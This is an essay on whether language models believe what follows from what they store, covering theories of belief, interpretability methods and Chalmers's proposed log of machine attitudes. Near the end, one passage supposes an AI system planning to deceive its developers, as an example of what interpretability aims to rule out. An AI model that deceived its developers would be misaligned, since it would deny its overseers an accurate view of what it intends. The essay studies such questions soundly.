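# Believing a proposition and believing things that imply it: attributing beliefs to language models

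## Belief, implication and how a language model holds information

A belief attribution is a claim that a person or system believes a proposition, such as the claim that a chatbot believes Lima is the capital of Peru. People make such claims about language models, the neural networks that generate text in products such as ChatGPT, usually based on the models' answers. Suppose two models both answer "Lima" when a user asks for the capital of Peru. The first has "Lima is the capital of Peru" stored and retrieves it directly. The second doesn't have that stored, so it combines two other stored facts, that the capital of Peru is the city where Francisco Pizarro died and that Pizarro died in Lima.

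We can call these the storing model and the combining model. Both give the same answer to this question, but if a trainer got them to accept that Pizarro died in Trujillo, the combining model would answer "Trujillo" and the storing model would still answer "Lima". A third, disconnected model could have the same two facts about Pizarro as the combining model but never put them together, and so have no answer. All three have enough information to establish that Lima is the capital of Peru. It is much less clear which of them believe this, and whether those that do are in the same state.

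### Propositions and what follows from them

A proposition is what a declarative sentence expresses, and it can be true or false. For example, "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Belief*, 2006). Philosophers also use the word for whatever fills several other roles, and David Lewis suspected that no single thing could fill them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions* deals with this by stipulating a definition and using the term cautiously.

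A propositional attitude is a mental state directed at a proposition. One person believes that it will rain, another hopes so, and a third doubts it. Belief is the attitude of taking the proposition to be true. Most beliefs are inactive most of the time, so someone asleep still believes that Paris is in France. Philosophers call the sleeper's belief dispositional, and they call a belief occurrent when the person is thinking about it. This distinction is easy to confuse with the one between the storing model and the combining model, because some authors also use "dispositional" for beliefs that nobody has stored. The two distinctions are different, since a stored belief can be active or inactive like any other.

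As a first approximation, a conclusion follows from some premises if there is no possible situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is not. The standard problem case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* is the step from "x is water" to "x is H2O", which can never lead from truth to falsehood but took chemists a great deal of work to discover. Most logicians therefore require more, usually that the step hold in virtue of its form. The argument about Lima meets this requirement, since "a is b, b is c, so a is c" is valid whatever the names stand for, but "Peter is Greg's mother's brother's son, so Peter is Greg's cousin" does not, because it depends on what "cousin" means. The distinction matters for machines because a system that misses the step about Peter may lack the definition of "cousin" and still be perfectly able to draw inferences.

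Closure is the principle that whoever believes some propositions believes everything that follows from them. The term comes from mathematics. Alspector-Kelly's *Epistemic Closure* defines a set as closed under a relation when its members stand in that relation only to other members. Queen Victoria's descendants, for instance, are closed under "is a parent of", since every child of a descendant is a descendant. The book is about knowledge. In the simplest version of closure for knowledge, if you know P, and P implies Q, then you know Q. A more careful version requires that you also know that P implies Q, and a still more careful one requires that you come to believe Q by competently deducing it from P. Applied to belief, the simplest version implies that even the disconnected model has the belief about Lima. The version that requires deduction gives no reason to attribute that belief to the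 disconnected model, because the model has deduced nothing.

It helps to have a more exact vocabulary for what lies between storing a proposition and merely being committed to it. Write S for the set of propositions that a system has stored, meaning that it holds them as such and can retrieve them directly. Write Cn(S) for everything that follows from S, and D(S, k) for what the system can reach from S with at most k units of computation. For a system that makes no mistakes in reasoning,

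S ⊆ D(S, k) ⊆ Cn(S).

A proposition is *stored* if it is in S, *derivable* if it is in D(S, k) but not in S, and *merely implied* if it is in Cn(S) but not in D(S, k). The computation needed to get from S to a proposition is its *derivation cost*. Calling a proposition derivable is not very informative unless k is stated, because a larger k turns merely implied propositions into derivable ones without changing what the system has stored.

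People seem to recognise something like the effort of derivation in their own thinking. Kaplan and Schubert (2000) use the question "Is 97 a prime number?" Most people who can answer it correctly have to think first, and the longer they take, the less inclined they are to claim that they knew all along. They say that they worked it out and now know it. So a derivation can also change S, because what was previously only derivable is now stored.

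The literature has a name for propositions that a believer has not stored, "implicit belief", but authors use it for two very different sets. In the entry on belief in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and likewise in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, an implicit belief is one whose content is easy to derive from what the person explicitly believes. Levesque (1984), in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, brought the term into the logic of belief, where, as Kaplan and Schubert explain, it covers the idealized belief of possible-worlds models, that is, everything implicit in what an agent believes, at any cost. For someone who knows the rules of arithmetic, that 97 is prime is an implicit belief in Levesque's sense and quite possibly not in the encyclopedias'. (Social psychologists have yet another use for the phrase: attitudes, often racist or sexist ones, that conflict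 with what a person consciously endorses.)

### Four theories of belief

Whether the combining model believes that Lima is the capital depends on what a belief is. Representationalists hold that to believe a proposition is to have a mental representation with that content, available for inference and for deciding what to do. In Jerry Fodor's version, the representations are sentences in an inner "language of thought". The storing model fits this view well. The combining model has no sentence about Lima being the capital, so a strict representationalist would have to deny it the belief. Few representationalists are that strict, because people seem to believe countless things they have never represented, such as that there are fewer than eleven planets. Representationalists commonly reply that people implicitly believe whatever they can quickly derive. Unlike storage, quickness comes in degrees,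 so no sharp line separates what someone implicitly believes from what they could work out but do not yet believe.

Some representationalists think the mind's representations are more like maps than sentences, which makes it harder to separate what is stored from what is derivable. If a cartographer moves a mountain north, its distance from the coast also changes, whereas changing the sentence "the peak is 15 km north of the river" alters no other sentence until somebody works out the consequences. So it makes little sense to ask which distances a map stores and which it only implies. The map view has trouble explaining how people can hold inconsistent beliefs, which a collection of sentences accommodates easily. Other philosophers have suggested that networks of simple connected units have representations that are not language-like at all. If so, whether a network stores a proposition or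 can only derive it may depend partly on how we choose to describe the network.

Dispositionalists hold that, whatever the inner machinery, to believe that Lima is the capital of Peru is to be disposed to act as though it were: to assert it, to rely on it in making plans, to be surprised by evidence against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an alien called Rudolfo, of unknown constitution, who settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points, whatever is inside his head. By this standard, the combining model believes that Lima is the capital if its dispositions are enough like a believer's. The disconnected model does not believe this, though it may be ready to assent to it once someone shows that its beliefs about Pizarro imply it. Such readiness is one of the usual marks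 of believing the premises, so it is part of the model's beliefs about Pizarro rather than a belief about the capital. The classic objection to dispositionalism is that behaviour also depends on other beliefs and desires (a person who expects rain and likes getting wet doesn't take an umbrella). Liberal dispositionalists therefore include other mental states and private reactions, such as feeling surprise, but it is hard to know what would count as their counterparts in a language model.

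Interpretationists also start from behaviour, and ask which beliefs an observer needs to attribute to make sense of it. For Daniel Dennett, a system believes P if treating it as a rational agent with that belief and suitable desires captures a pattern in its behaviour. P need not be stored, or even derivable from what is stored, so long as attributing the belief predicts behaviour well. Dennett's example is a chess program that nearly always brings its queen out early, although its programmers gave it no instruction to do so, nor any from which one could quickly derive it. An interpretationist can readily say that the program believes it should bring its queen out early, whereas a representationalist who accepts this as a belief is close to giving up representationalism. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) sides with Dennett on language models. It ties having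 a belief to how well attributing it predicts behaviour, partly because this is a more liberal test than looking for an explicit representation. The paper admits that the test is harder to apply to models than to people or animals, because a change of context easily changes what a model seems to believe, and models tend to treat the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

Functionalists define a belief by its typical causes and effects, much as one defines a hard drive by what it does in a computer, not by its material. They commonly list this causal relation: reflecting on Q and on "if Q then P" typically causes the belief that P. On a plain reading, the combining model therefore comes to believe that Lima is the capital in the course of answering, and before that had only the information needed to infer it. But functionalism is compatible with both representationalism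 and interpretationism, so a functionalist can also adopt either view's treatment of propositions that a believer has not yet stored.

According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the classic literature allowed thermostats and chess computers real beliefs only on a strongly dispositionalist view. Language models could count as having beliefs under more of the theories if their representations are complex enough. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) surveys the current positions, which range from the view that attributing beliefs to a model is a category error to realism about those beliefs. Between these is David Chalmers's proposal to speak of "generalized" attitudes, which need not share every feature of human belief. For representationalists, at least, whether a model has beliefs depends on what happens inside the network.

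### From text to the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its *weights* are the numbers attached to the connections between the network's units. Training adjusts the weights over an enormous body of text so that the model assigns a high probability to the token that comes next, and further training makes it an assistant that follows instructions. What training rewards is different from what the network computes to get the reward, so it doesn't follow from this training that the model only predicts tokens. Millière and Buckner call that inference the redescription fallacy.

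The *activations* are the numbers that the network computes from a particular input. Unlike the weights, they change with the input. The network first turns each token into a list of numbers, which a stack of *layers* then revises one layer at a time. A mechanism called attention lets each position take in information from other positions. For example, in "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can bring information about "class" to the position of "it". The network uses the output of the final layer to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. One run from the input to these probabilities is called a *forward pass*. The system writes a whole answer by repeatedly adding a token to the text and running the network again on the longer text.

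Nowhere in the weights is there a line that reads "Lima is the capital of Peru". What the weights provide is a way of getting from "The capital of Peru is" to a high probability for "Lima". To call the proposition stored, then, has to mean that the network gets there directly, without going through other facts such as where Pizarro died. (A user can also write the fact into the prompt, where it is available for that conversation and leaves the weights as they were.)

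A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence. With *written reasoning*, also known as chain of thought, the model writes out intermediate steps that later passes can use as input, so it can solve serial problems that a single pass cannot. This suggests stating k for a language model as either a single forward pass or a given length of written reasoning. The disconnected model might fail within one pass but succeed once it can write down where Pizarro died. Its written steps would still be weak evidence of how it reached the answer. Millière and Buckner cite findings that the validity of a model's reasoning text can be surprisingly unrelated to whether the final answer is right, and that some models did better after training on nonsensical reasoning. A right answer after written reasoning shows that the model can reach the proposition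 within that effort, whether or not it used the written steps.

### Looking inside the network

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from a network's activations, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. If the probe does well on sentences it wasn't trained on, the activations carry that information, but the network may not use it. Finding "Lima" with a probe also wouldn't distinguish the storing model from the combining model, because the combining model's activations will contain "Lima" too once it has worked out the answer.

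*Ablation* means deleting or corrupting part of the activations to see what the network can no longer do. In an experiment described by Millière and Buckner, Lasri and colleagues (2022) erased information about singular and plural, and the model got worse at matching verbs to subjects. This is good evidence that the model had been using that information. In the Lima case, erasing information about Pizarro should disrupt the combining model's answer but not the storing model's. But a crude deletion can also disrupt other things, and if performance doesn't drop, the network may have another way to get the answer.

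In *activation patching*, researchers replace some activations in one run with those from another. Suppose they replace the activations that represent Pizarro with activations from a run about the Inca ruler Atahualpa, who died in Cajamarca. If the model now names Cajamarca as the capital of Peru, it was using information about Pizarro to reach its original answer. Patching can show that particular activations cause an answer for the inputs and the place in the network that the researchers chose, but it does not by itself show what those activations represent or how else the model could reach the answer.

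*Model editing* changes a model's weights so that it gives a different answer about a chosen fact from then on. Researchers could edit a model to say that Pizarro died in Trujillo, then ask it for the capital of Peru to test whether the consequences of a fact change along with it. A successful edit does not prove that the old fact was stored in the edited weights, since the new weights may only override something stored elsewhere.

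Millière and Buckner call an activation pattern a representation only if it carries information about something, which a probe can test, and the network uses that information, which an intervention can test. They add that a representation must be capable of being wrong. Neither test establishes this; it requires a theory of what the pattern is for, usually one that appeals to what training selected it to do. Given such a theory, researchers can also check whether a particular error came from a misrepresentation. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, and a probe reads "plural" from its activations. If shifting the activations to "singular" corrects the verb, researchers have some reason to think that the network had represented the subject wrongly and that this caused the wrong verb.

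## Chalmers's proposed log of machine beliefs and the problem of "p or q"

These experiments test for one representation at a time, which researchers have to choose beforehand. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes the much more ambitious goal of keeping a running log of everything an AI system believes, wants and expects. Most of the paper, a rough draft from January 2025, discusses what such a log would contain and how researchers might build one. In passing, it raises a problem about the word "or". If a system believes that Lima is the capital of Peru, should the log also list a belief that Lima is the capital of Peru or snow is green?

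### What the log would record

For Chalmers, each entry in the log needs both a proposition and the system's attitude towards it. A list of active concepts would not be enough, because if *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". The proposition alone would not be enough either, because a system that represents lenders as often refusing loans to some group may believe that they do, or may have it as a goal.

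The paper gives a very simple example of a log for a system playing chess. The log starts with the system's goal of winning the game, followed by its judgment, with credence 0.8, that moving its queen to f8 will win (credence is degree of belief, on a scale from 0 to 1). Next come its goal of making that move and the move itself.

The idea descends from David Lewis's "Radical Interpretation" (1974), which sets the task of working out what a man called Karl believes, desires and means, given all the physical facts about him. A year earlier, Donald Davidson had set a version of this task in which the interpreter may use only Karl's behaviour. Nobody has all the physical facts about a human being, so Lewis's task was never practical. But developers know nearly everything about what a neural network computes, as Chalmers points out, and they can also find out what it would do under other conditions.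 His logging system would use those computational facts, and perhaps some facts about the network's environment, to produce the list of attitudes.

Chalmers says that a neural network's activations encode its occurrent attitudes and its weights encode its dispositional ones. While a model answers a question about chess, its judgment about the next move would therefore be in its activations, and its belief about the capital of Peru would be in its weights.

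Chalmers defines the log in terms of *generalized* propositional attitudes so that he doesn't first have to show that AI systems have minds. These attitudes include states that play some of the role of beliefs and goals without being mental. A thermostat has them, since it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. Animals with map-like representations of places have them too, even if nothing in their heads resembles a sentence. He treats whether any AI system has beliefs in a fuller sense as a separate question, and a partly verbal one, because he thinks "belief" names several different notions.

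No existing method comes close to producing the log. Probing and model editing only deal with propositions that someone has picked in advance. *Sparse auto-encoders* are less limited in this way. These are small networks that re-describe another network's activations using a very large number of units, of which only a few are active at once. One that Templeton and colleagues (2024) trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million units, with about 100 active at a time. Just under half of the units seemed to have an interpretable meaning, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, although Claude itself did the interpreting. Running the encoder while the model works would give a log of active units, many of which represent concepts. But the concepts *Australia* and *hot* are not enough to make the proposition that Australia is hot, and the log would leave out whatever the model believes but isn't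 using. Written reasoning comes in whole sentences, but it is weak evidence of how a model reached its answer and, as Chalmers notes, it probably leaves out a great deal.

### An endless list of disjunctions

Even if somebody built a complete logging system, Chalmers says it might never finish, because a system that believes p "arguably dispositionally believes p-or-q for all q". In the Lima example, any sentence in the language could replace "snow is green".

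The list would be countably infinite. Every English sentence is a finite string of characters from a finite alphabet, so one could in principle number all the sentences, going from shortest to longest and alphabetically within each length. Writing "Lima is the capital of Peru or" in front of every one produces a list of the same size. There may be more propositions than sentences. If a proposition is a set of possible worlds, as some philosophers hold, and there are infinitely many worlds, then there are uncountably many propositions, and a log written in sentences could not state most of them. An actual language model accepts only inputs up to some maximum length, so users could ask it only finitely many questions.

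Chalmers suggests shortening the log by including only occurrent attitudes, or only the most significant ones on some scale, or by searching for attitudes that meet some criterion. Each of these would make the log manageable, but each has a problem. Restricting the log to occurrent attitudes removes nearly all the disjunctions, since the system has never considered them, but it also removes nearly everything the system knows and any goal that happens to be inactive. A safety team would presumably want to know about an inactive goal before it became active. Ranking attitudes by significance would put most disjunctions near the bottom, because "p or q" is less informative than p. But a proposition's significance has little to do with whether the system has stored it. "This user is a child" may be the most significant thing a model could infer from a conversation, and the model may not have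 inferred it. Whether a search for "p or q" returns anything depends on whether the system counts as believing it, which is what we wanted to know.

The paper defines dispositional attitudes as ones that are typically inactive but *can be activated*, and that a network encodes in its weights. The first condition can hold without the second when a network has stored p and has some general machinery for handling "or". The network can judge that p or q as soon as someone asks, but its weights contain only what it needs to work out the answer, and nothing for that disjunction in particular.

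If being activatable is enough for belief, the problem isn't limited to disjunctions. The definition doesn't limit the amount or kind of computation needed to make an inactive belief active, so a system that has stored the axioms of arithmetic would already believe any theorem it could eventually prove. In the terms introduced earlier, the definition has no k, so it cannot distinguish stored propositions from derivable ones. Chalmers does say "arguably", and he uses the example to show that a log could be too long, not to defend a theory of what people or machines believe. But anyone who builds the log will still have to decide whether to include "p or q".

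Chalmers wants to base the log on theories of mental content, but these do not obviously settle this. On many of them, a state carries information about what it correlates with under the relevant conditions, and represents it for that reason. A unit that is active only when p is true is also active only when "p or q" is true, so in one sense it carries the information that p or q. The unit is inactive when q is true and p is false, which is a reason to say that it represents only p, but whether that reason is decisive depends on how strict a correlation the theory requires. On other theories, what a state represents depends on its use, including what it causes. The same unit causes the network to answer "yes" to "p or q?", so on a liberal reading of "use" it also represents "p or q".

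### Two networks with the same answers

A case small enough to count makes it easier to see what the definition leaves out. The case has 2,000 simple sentences, chosen so that any combination of them could be true together. Two networks each believe the same 1,000 of them and have no view on the rest. Users can ask about any single sentence or any two joined by "or", and the networks answer "yes" or "don't know".

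Ignoring order, there are 2,000 × 1,999 / 2 = 1,999,000 disjunctions of two different sentences. The networks believe neither sentence in 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 of these. The other 1,499,500 each contain at least one sentence that the networks believe, so the networks should answer "yes" to them.

The *table network* has 1,500,500 entries, one for each "yes" answer to 1,000 sentences and 1,499,500 disjunctions. The *rule network* has entries only for the 1,000 sentences, plus a rule that looks up the parts of a disjunction in order and answers "yes" when it finds one of them. The two networks answer all 2,001,000 questions the same way, so a log based on what they can be brought to judge would be the same for both.

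Now choose one of the 1,000 believed sentences, call it p, and delete its entry from each network.

| Question | How many | Table network | Rule network |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1 | changes to "don't know" | changes to "don't know" |
| p or a sentence that the network still believes | 999 | still "yes" | still "yes" |
| p or a sentence on which it has no view | 1,000 | still "yes" | changes to "don't know" |
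| All questions without p | 1,999,000 | no change | no change |

One answer changes in the table network and 1,001 change in the rule network. The table network's resulting answers are consistent, but it has kept 1,000 disjunctions after losing p, which was their only support. People often know that one of two things is true without knowing which, but they have evidence for the disjunction itself. For example, someone who sees a single set of wet footprints in the hall may know that Ann or Bob has come home.

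The consequences are worse if p is false and a trainer corrects it. Suppose the trainer replaces p with "not p" in both networks and gives both the rule that they may infer B from "A or B" and "not A". The rule network infers nothing new, because it no longer accepts any disjunction whose only support was p. The table network still has an entry for "p or q" for each of the 1,000 sentences q on which it had no view, so it now infers all 1,000 without evidence for any of them.

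The networks also learn differently. If a trainer adds an entry for one of the sentences on which they had no view, the rule network gives 1,000 new "yes" answers, one to that sentence and 999 to its disjunctions with the sentences on which it still has no view. The table network gives only one new "yes" answer. Deleting the rule would remove all 1,499,500 of the rule network's answers about disjunctions, whereas deleting a single entry from the table network would not remove all of its answers about them.

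These differences are the main reason to think that believing p and having stored "p or q" are different states. The difference might not show in the answers of a reasoner that never missed a consequence of its beliefs, but both networks sometimes miss consequences. The entry "believes p or q" would be the same in both logs, but predicting what will happen after a correction requires knowing which kind of network it is. A real network might also be a mixture, with stored entries for a few disjunctions that came up often in training and a rule for the others.

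### Limiting the cost

One remedy is to add the missing limit to the definition. The log would then include an inactive proposition only if the system could activate it with at most some amount of computation c, measured, for example, by the number of steps or the size of the circuit needed. This limit is the k of the earlier definitions, now used to decide what goes into the log.

We can apply this to the two networks by counting each lookup as one step and applying the rule as another. The table network answers any question it has an entry for in one step. The rule network can answer "yes" to a single sentence in one step, but it needs up to three for a disjunction of two. With a cutoff of one, the rule network's log has 1,000 entries and the table network's has 1,500,500. With a cutoff of three, the two logs are identical. With a cutoff of four, the rule network's log also includes the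 1,165,167,000 disjunctions of three sentences that contain at least one sentence it believes, while the table network's log doesn't change. Oddly, with a cutoff of two, if the rule network believes p and has no view on q, its log would include "p or q" but leave out "q or p", because it can answer the first in two steps but needs three for the second.

A defender of the cutoff can say that c should depend on what the log is for. A company whose model has to answer in a single forward pass mostly needs to know what the model can conclude in one pass, but if the model can write out thousands of steps before it acts, then what it can conclude in thousands of steps matters. I think this answers much of the complaint about arbitrariness, since many useful measurements depend on a threshold chosen for a purpose. But the same weights would then have a longer list of beliefs in one product than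 in another, which will bother anyone who expected the log to describe the system alone.

The more serious difficulty is that a cutoff on computation doesn't show whether the answer to "p or q" depends on the entry for p, which is what predicts the effect of deleting p. Imagine a third network that stores all 1,500,500 entries but searches them inefficiently, so that finding a disjunction takes three units. It needs about as much computation as the rule network, but if we delete p, it behaves exactly like the table network. The amount of computation is still worth knowing, because it helps predict what a system is likely to manage in the time available, but a log that recorded only that amount would miss the dependency.

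### Recording reasons and mechanisms

Chalmers's proposal already includes two extensions that could record it. *Reason logging* would link an earlier attitude to a later one whenever the earlier one played a substantial part in forming the later one. *Mechanism logging* would record which internal mechanisms are responsible for an attitude.

When a user asks the rule network about "p or q", the log could then show a judgment that p, linked to a subsequent judgment that p or q. For the table network, it would show only the judgment that p or q. So the complaint that Chalmers's log would erase the difference between the networks applies to a bare list of dispositional beliefs, but not to everything he proposes. Even without the links, a log of occurrent judgments might show p becoming active in the rule network but not in the table network, if a lookup counts as a judgment.

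Reason logging also has a gap, because it defines a link by how an attitude formed. Suppose the table network began with only the 1,000 sentences, worked out each disjunction during training and saved the result. Its belief that p played a substantial part in forming the entry for "p or q", so the log should contain the link. But the entry no longer depends on p and would survive p's deletion. Similarly, people often remember a conclusion but forget the argument for it. To predict a correction's effects, the link would have to record what an attitude depends on now, which may be quite different from what it was formed from. Disjunctions that nobody has asked about are also a problem, because attitudes to them have never formed and so have no history to record.

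Mechanism logging avoids both problems. For the rule network, the log could record that the network answers any disjunction, including those no one has asked about, by looking up the parts and applying the rule. Once the log contains that line, there is little reason to write out the 1,499,500 disjunctions, because a reader can work them out from the 1,000 sentences and the rule. A log with those 1,001 lines describes the rule network better than one with 1,500,500. Listing what a system has stored and the rules it applies also shortens the log, and unlike a cutoff, it keeps the information needed to predict what happens after a deletion.

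That works because we designed the rule network and know its rule. A trained network does not come with a list of its rules, and it may handle "or" unreliably, depending on the sentences or the wording. If so, the reader could not simply work out the rest, and someone would have to test whether the network applies the rule to a given pair. Chalmers asks for reasons and mechanisms only "wherever possible", and he expects thought logging to take decades.

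### Quasi-beliefs

More recently, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers has used the notion of a *quasi-belief*, which makes no reference to what is inside the system. A system has a quasi-belief that p if an appropriate scheme for interpreting behaviour would interpret it as believing p. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers is stipulating the meaning of a new word. The definition leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs, so people can discuss whether a model takes itself to be writing code for Linux or for Windows without first agreeing on whether it has a mind. The prefix can mislead, since "the model only has quasi-beliefs" sounds like a claim that it has no real beliefs. In the abstract for a talk in May 2026, Chalmers says that language models are "at least" quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs, which allows that they may be more than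 that.

The table network and the rule network have exactly the same quasi-beliefs if their behaviour consists only of their answers to the 2,001,000 questions. This is much like Davidson's version of the interpreter's task, where the only evidence is what Karl does. If behaviour also includes how the networks respond to new information, an interpreter may be able to tell them apart. Suppose a user tells each network in conversation that p is false, and each then treats p as if a trainer had deleted it. The rule network will give up 1,000 disjunctions that the table network keeps, and the interpreter could reasonably conclude that only the rule network had been relying on p. An interpretation scheme can therefore reflect the difference in the quasi-beliefs it attributes, but only if it takes account of how answers change as well as what they are. Even then, it would not attribute different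 quasi-beliefs about "p or q" before the user said anything.

Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, thinks that the notion of quasi-belief postpones a question philosophers will eventually have to answer, which is whether a model has a belief or only a quasi-belief. His example is ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that produced many of its replies by turning the user's statements into questions. One could say that ELIZA had a quasi-desire to know more about the person it was talking to, but to Congdon the difference between ELIZA and a language model doesn't feel like one of degree. His argument relies heavily on that feeling, and a defender of the notion could reply that an interpreter would find very few stable quasi-beliefs in ELIZA and a great many in a current model. But the two networks give Congdon some support that doesn't depend on feeling, because they start with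 the same quasi-beliefs and still differ in a way that matters for what they will do next.

### Whether circuits make belief talk unnecessary

If the networks differ in their lookups and rules, perhaps we should describe them in those terms and stop talking about dispositional beliefs. The problem of "p or q" then never arises. One network has an entry for the disjunction and the other computes it, and this description doesn't seem to leave out any fact about what they believe. On this view, adding a limit on how much computation it can take to derive a belief is just a clumsy way of getting back to what the circuits already show.

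Chalmers describes himself as an explanatory pluralist, and he grants that an algorithmic explanation will often predict a system's behaviour better than one in terms of its attitudes. He claims only that the latter has its own advantages. People can understand it, it gives the reasons why a system did something, and it can capture patterns that different mechanisms share. The two networks share such a pattern. "It believes p" correctly predicts how both will answer "p?" and all 1,999 disjunctions containing p, even if we don't know which network is which. It fails when we delete p and ask about the disjunctions again, and there we need the algorithm. The objection shows that belief talk is useful over a narrower range of situations than a list of dispositional beliefs would suggest, but I don't see that it shows more.

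The description in terms of circuits also relies on propositions, because calling something an entry *for p* says what it represents. If we described only numbers and connections, we could not say that the table network has an entry for "p or q" while the rule network has none. Someone who distinguishes the networks in this way accepts that they hold propositions, but objects to treating a stored proposition and a derivable one as the same kind of state. Chalmers could accept that objection without giving up the project. He allows that familiar attitudes such as belief may need refining if they are to explain AI systems well, and distinguishing stored from derivable propositions could be one such refinement.

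It is harder to answer someone who doubts that propositions are a natural unit for neural networks. Much of human thought consists of images and sensations, which are hard to translate into propositions, and a network's internal states might be even less like sentences. If so, there may often be no good answer to whether a network stores "p or q" or computes it. But the claims people most want to rule out about an AI system, such as that it is planning to deceive its developers, are about its beliefs and goals. Even a complete account of its circuits could not rule out such a plan until someone had worked out which circuits would amount to one.

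## Beliefs people hold without having thought of them

The question of whether believing p means also believing "p or q" arises for people too, and with much more ordinary propositions. Dennett (1977), in *Critical Notice of J. Fodor, The Language of Thought*, supposed that his readers already knew that wild zebras don't wear overcoats, but guessed that none of them had thought of it until he mentioned it. Hardly anyone has considered whether the solar system has fewer than a thousand planets, but nearly everyone would agree at once that it does. Philosophers often call these *tacit beliefs*, though they disagree about whether people have them before being asked.

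There are reasons both for and against saying that people believe zebras don't wear overcoats before they have thought about it. A tourist who saw a zebra in an overcoat would be astonished, and it would be odd for her to say, after reading Dennett's review, that she had just learned something about zebras. But she may never have thought about zebras and overcoats together, so it isn't obvious what in her mind could have been the belief.

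### Stored beliefs and quick conclusions

Someone who thinks that beliefs are representations in memory could say that the tourist did not believe it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) come close to this in *Against dispositionalism*. They reserve literal belief for what a person has stored, and they accept that this will often conflict with how people ordinarily talk. Most defenders of storage also count as beliefs whatever a person can quickly derive from what they have stored, a proposal that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Dennett's early papers. On this view, anyone who has stored that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than a thousand.

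Hartry Field (1978) and William Lycan (1986) both discussed the lack of a sharp limit on how quickly someone must be able to derive a proposition to count as believing it. Wherever we set a limit, it has strange results. If it were one second, people would lose beliefs when they were tired and regain them when they were alert again. We would also be holding derived propositions to a stricter standard than stored ones. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum point out that recalling the password for a website you haven't visited in a while may take longer than judging that there are more atoms in the universe than presidents called Bush, which you have presumably never considered. We wouldn't conclude from the delay that you had no belief about the password.

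It is also unclear which inferences should count. "There are fewer than a thousand planets" follows logically from "there are eight planets", given some arithmetic. But "wild zebras don't wear overcoats" may not follow from anything the tourist has stored. She knows that zebras are striped and live in Africa, but that is compatible with their wearing coats. She reaches the conclusion by making a reasonable guess from what animals are generally like. So the set of logical consequences, Cn(S), may leave out Dennett's example.

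The view that people already believe whatever they would quickly infer has problems too. In a puzzle by the psychologist Shane Frederick, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people quickly conclude that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. A shopkeeper who would make this mistake might have stored both facts without ever thinking about the price of the ball alone. On this view, he already has the false belief that the ball costs ten cents, even though he has not yet made the faulty inference.

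The hardest cases are conclusions that a person could easily draw but never does. Suppose Ruth knows that her pharmacy closes on public holidays and that Monday is a public holiday. If anyone asked her on Sunday whether the pharmacy would be open the next day, she would immediately say no. Nobody asks, and on Monday she walks to the pharmacy and finds it shut. By the test of swift derivation, she believed all along that it would be shut, so it is very hard to understand why she went.

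### Believing and being ready to believe

Robert Audi's *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe* (1994) distinguishes a dispositional belief, which a person already has, from a disposition to believe, which is only a readiness to form a belief when the question comes up. The sleeper has a dispositional belief that Paris is in France, and she would retrieve it if someone woke her and asked where Paris is. Ruth had only a disposition to believe, because she would have formed a new belief if someone had asked her about the pharmacy.

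Ruth's neighbour Paul remembers the pharmacist telling him last week that the shop would be shut on Monday. If asked on Sunday whether it would be open the next day, Ruth and Paul would both say no, perhaps equally fast. But on Monday Paul stays at home because he believes that the pharmacy is shut, while Ruth, who is only disposed to believe it, goes there.

On this view, people have far fewer beliefs than it seems, and the tourist was only disposed to believe that zebras don't wear overcoats. Her astonishment doesn't prove otherwise, since seeing the overcoat could have prompted her to form the belief. It is harder to treat every unconsidered proposition this way. Someone who strides into an unfamiliar room relies on the floor to hold her, usually without having considered whether it will. Nothing has to prompt this reliance, and it explains her behaviour much as a belief would. A defender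 of Audi could reply that she merely lacks the belief that the floor is weak, but then a lot of everyday behaviour would depend on people lacking certain beliefs.

### Partly believing

Dispositionalists think that whether someone believes a proposition doesn't depend on whether her mind has stored it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains their view by comparing beliefs to personality traits. Just as no single mental state has to make someone extraverted, no single state has to make the tourist believe that zebras don't wear overcoats. She would agree if asked, doubt a friend who claimed to have seen a zebra in a coat, and draw a zebra without one. Dispositionalists consider this good reason to say that she already believed it.

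Ruth's dispositions are more mixed, since she would give the right answer but doesn't act on it. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Eric Schwitzgebel calls cases like this "in-between" believing. His examples include Ben, who reads an email saying that the bridge on his way to work will close for a month. Ben realises at once that he will need another route, but he drives towards the bridge on each of the next two days. Another is Juliet, a professor who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent, but is more surprised by an insightful comment when it comes from a black student.

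Schwitzgebel thinks it would be misleading to say either that Juliet believes the races are equal or that she doesn't. "Believes" is vague in the way that "tall" is, and describing what Juliet is disposed to do is more informative, just as giving a man's height as five foot eleven is more informative than saying whether he is tall. A simple answer can still be good enough for a particular purpose. If we only want to know which side she will take in a debate, we can say that she believes the races are equal. A black student advising another about her class could reasonably say that she doesn't.

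Schwitzgebel argues that there are in-between cases of belief because belief involves many dispositions, and people can have some of them without the rest. Someone who believes that the ice is thin may fail to warn other skaters because he hasn't seen them, and this failure doesn't count against his having the belief. But there must be some limit on which excuses we accept, or we could attribute almost any belief to anyone. Some people will then have only some of the dispositions and no acceptable excuse for lacking the rest. Schwitzgebel says that representationalists should accept in-between cases too, because they think a representation has to play a certain role to be a belief, and it may play only part of that role.

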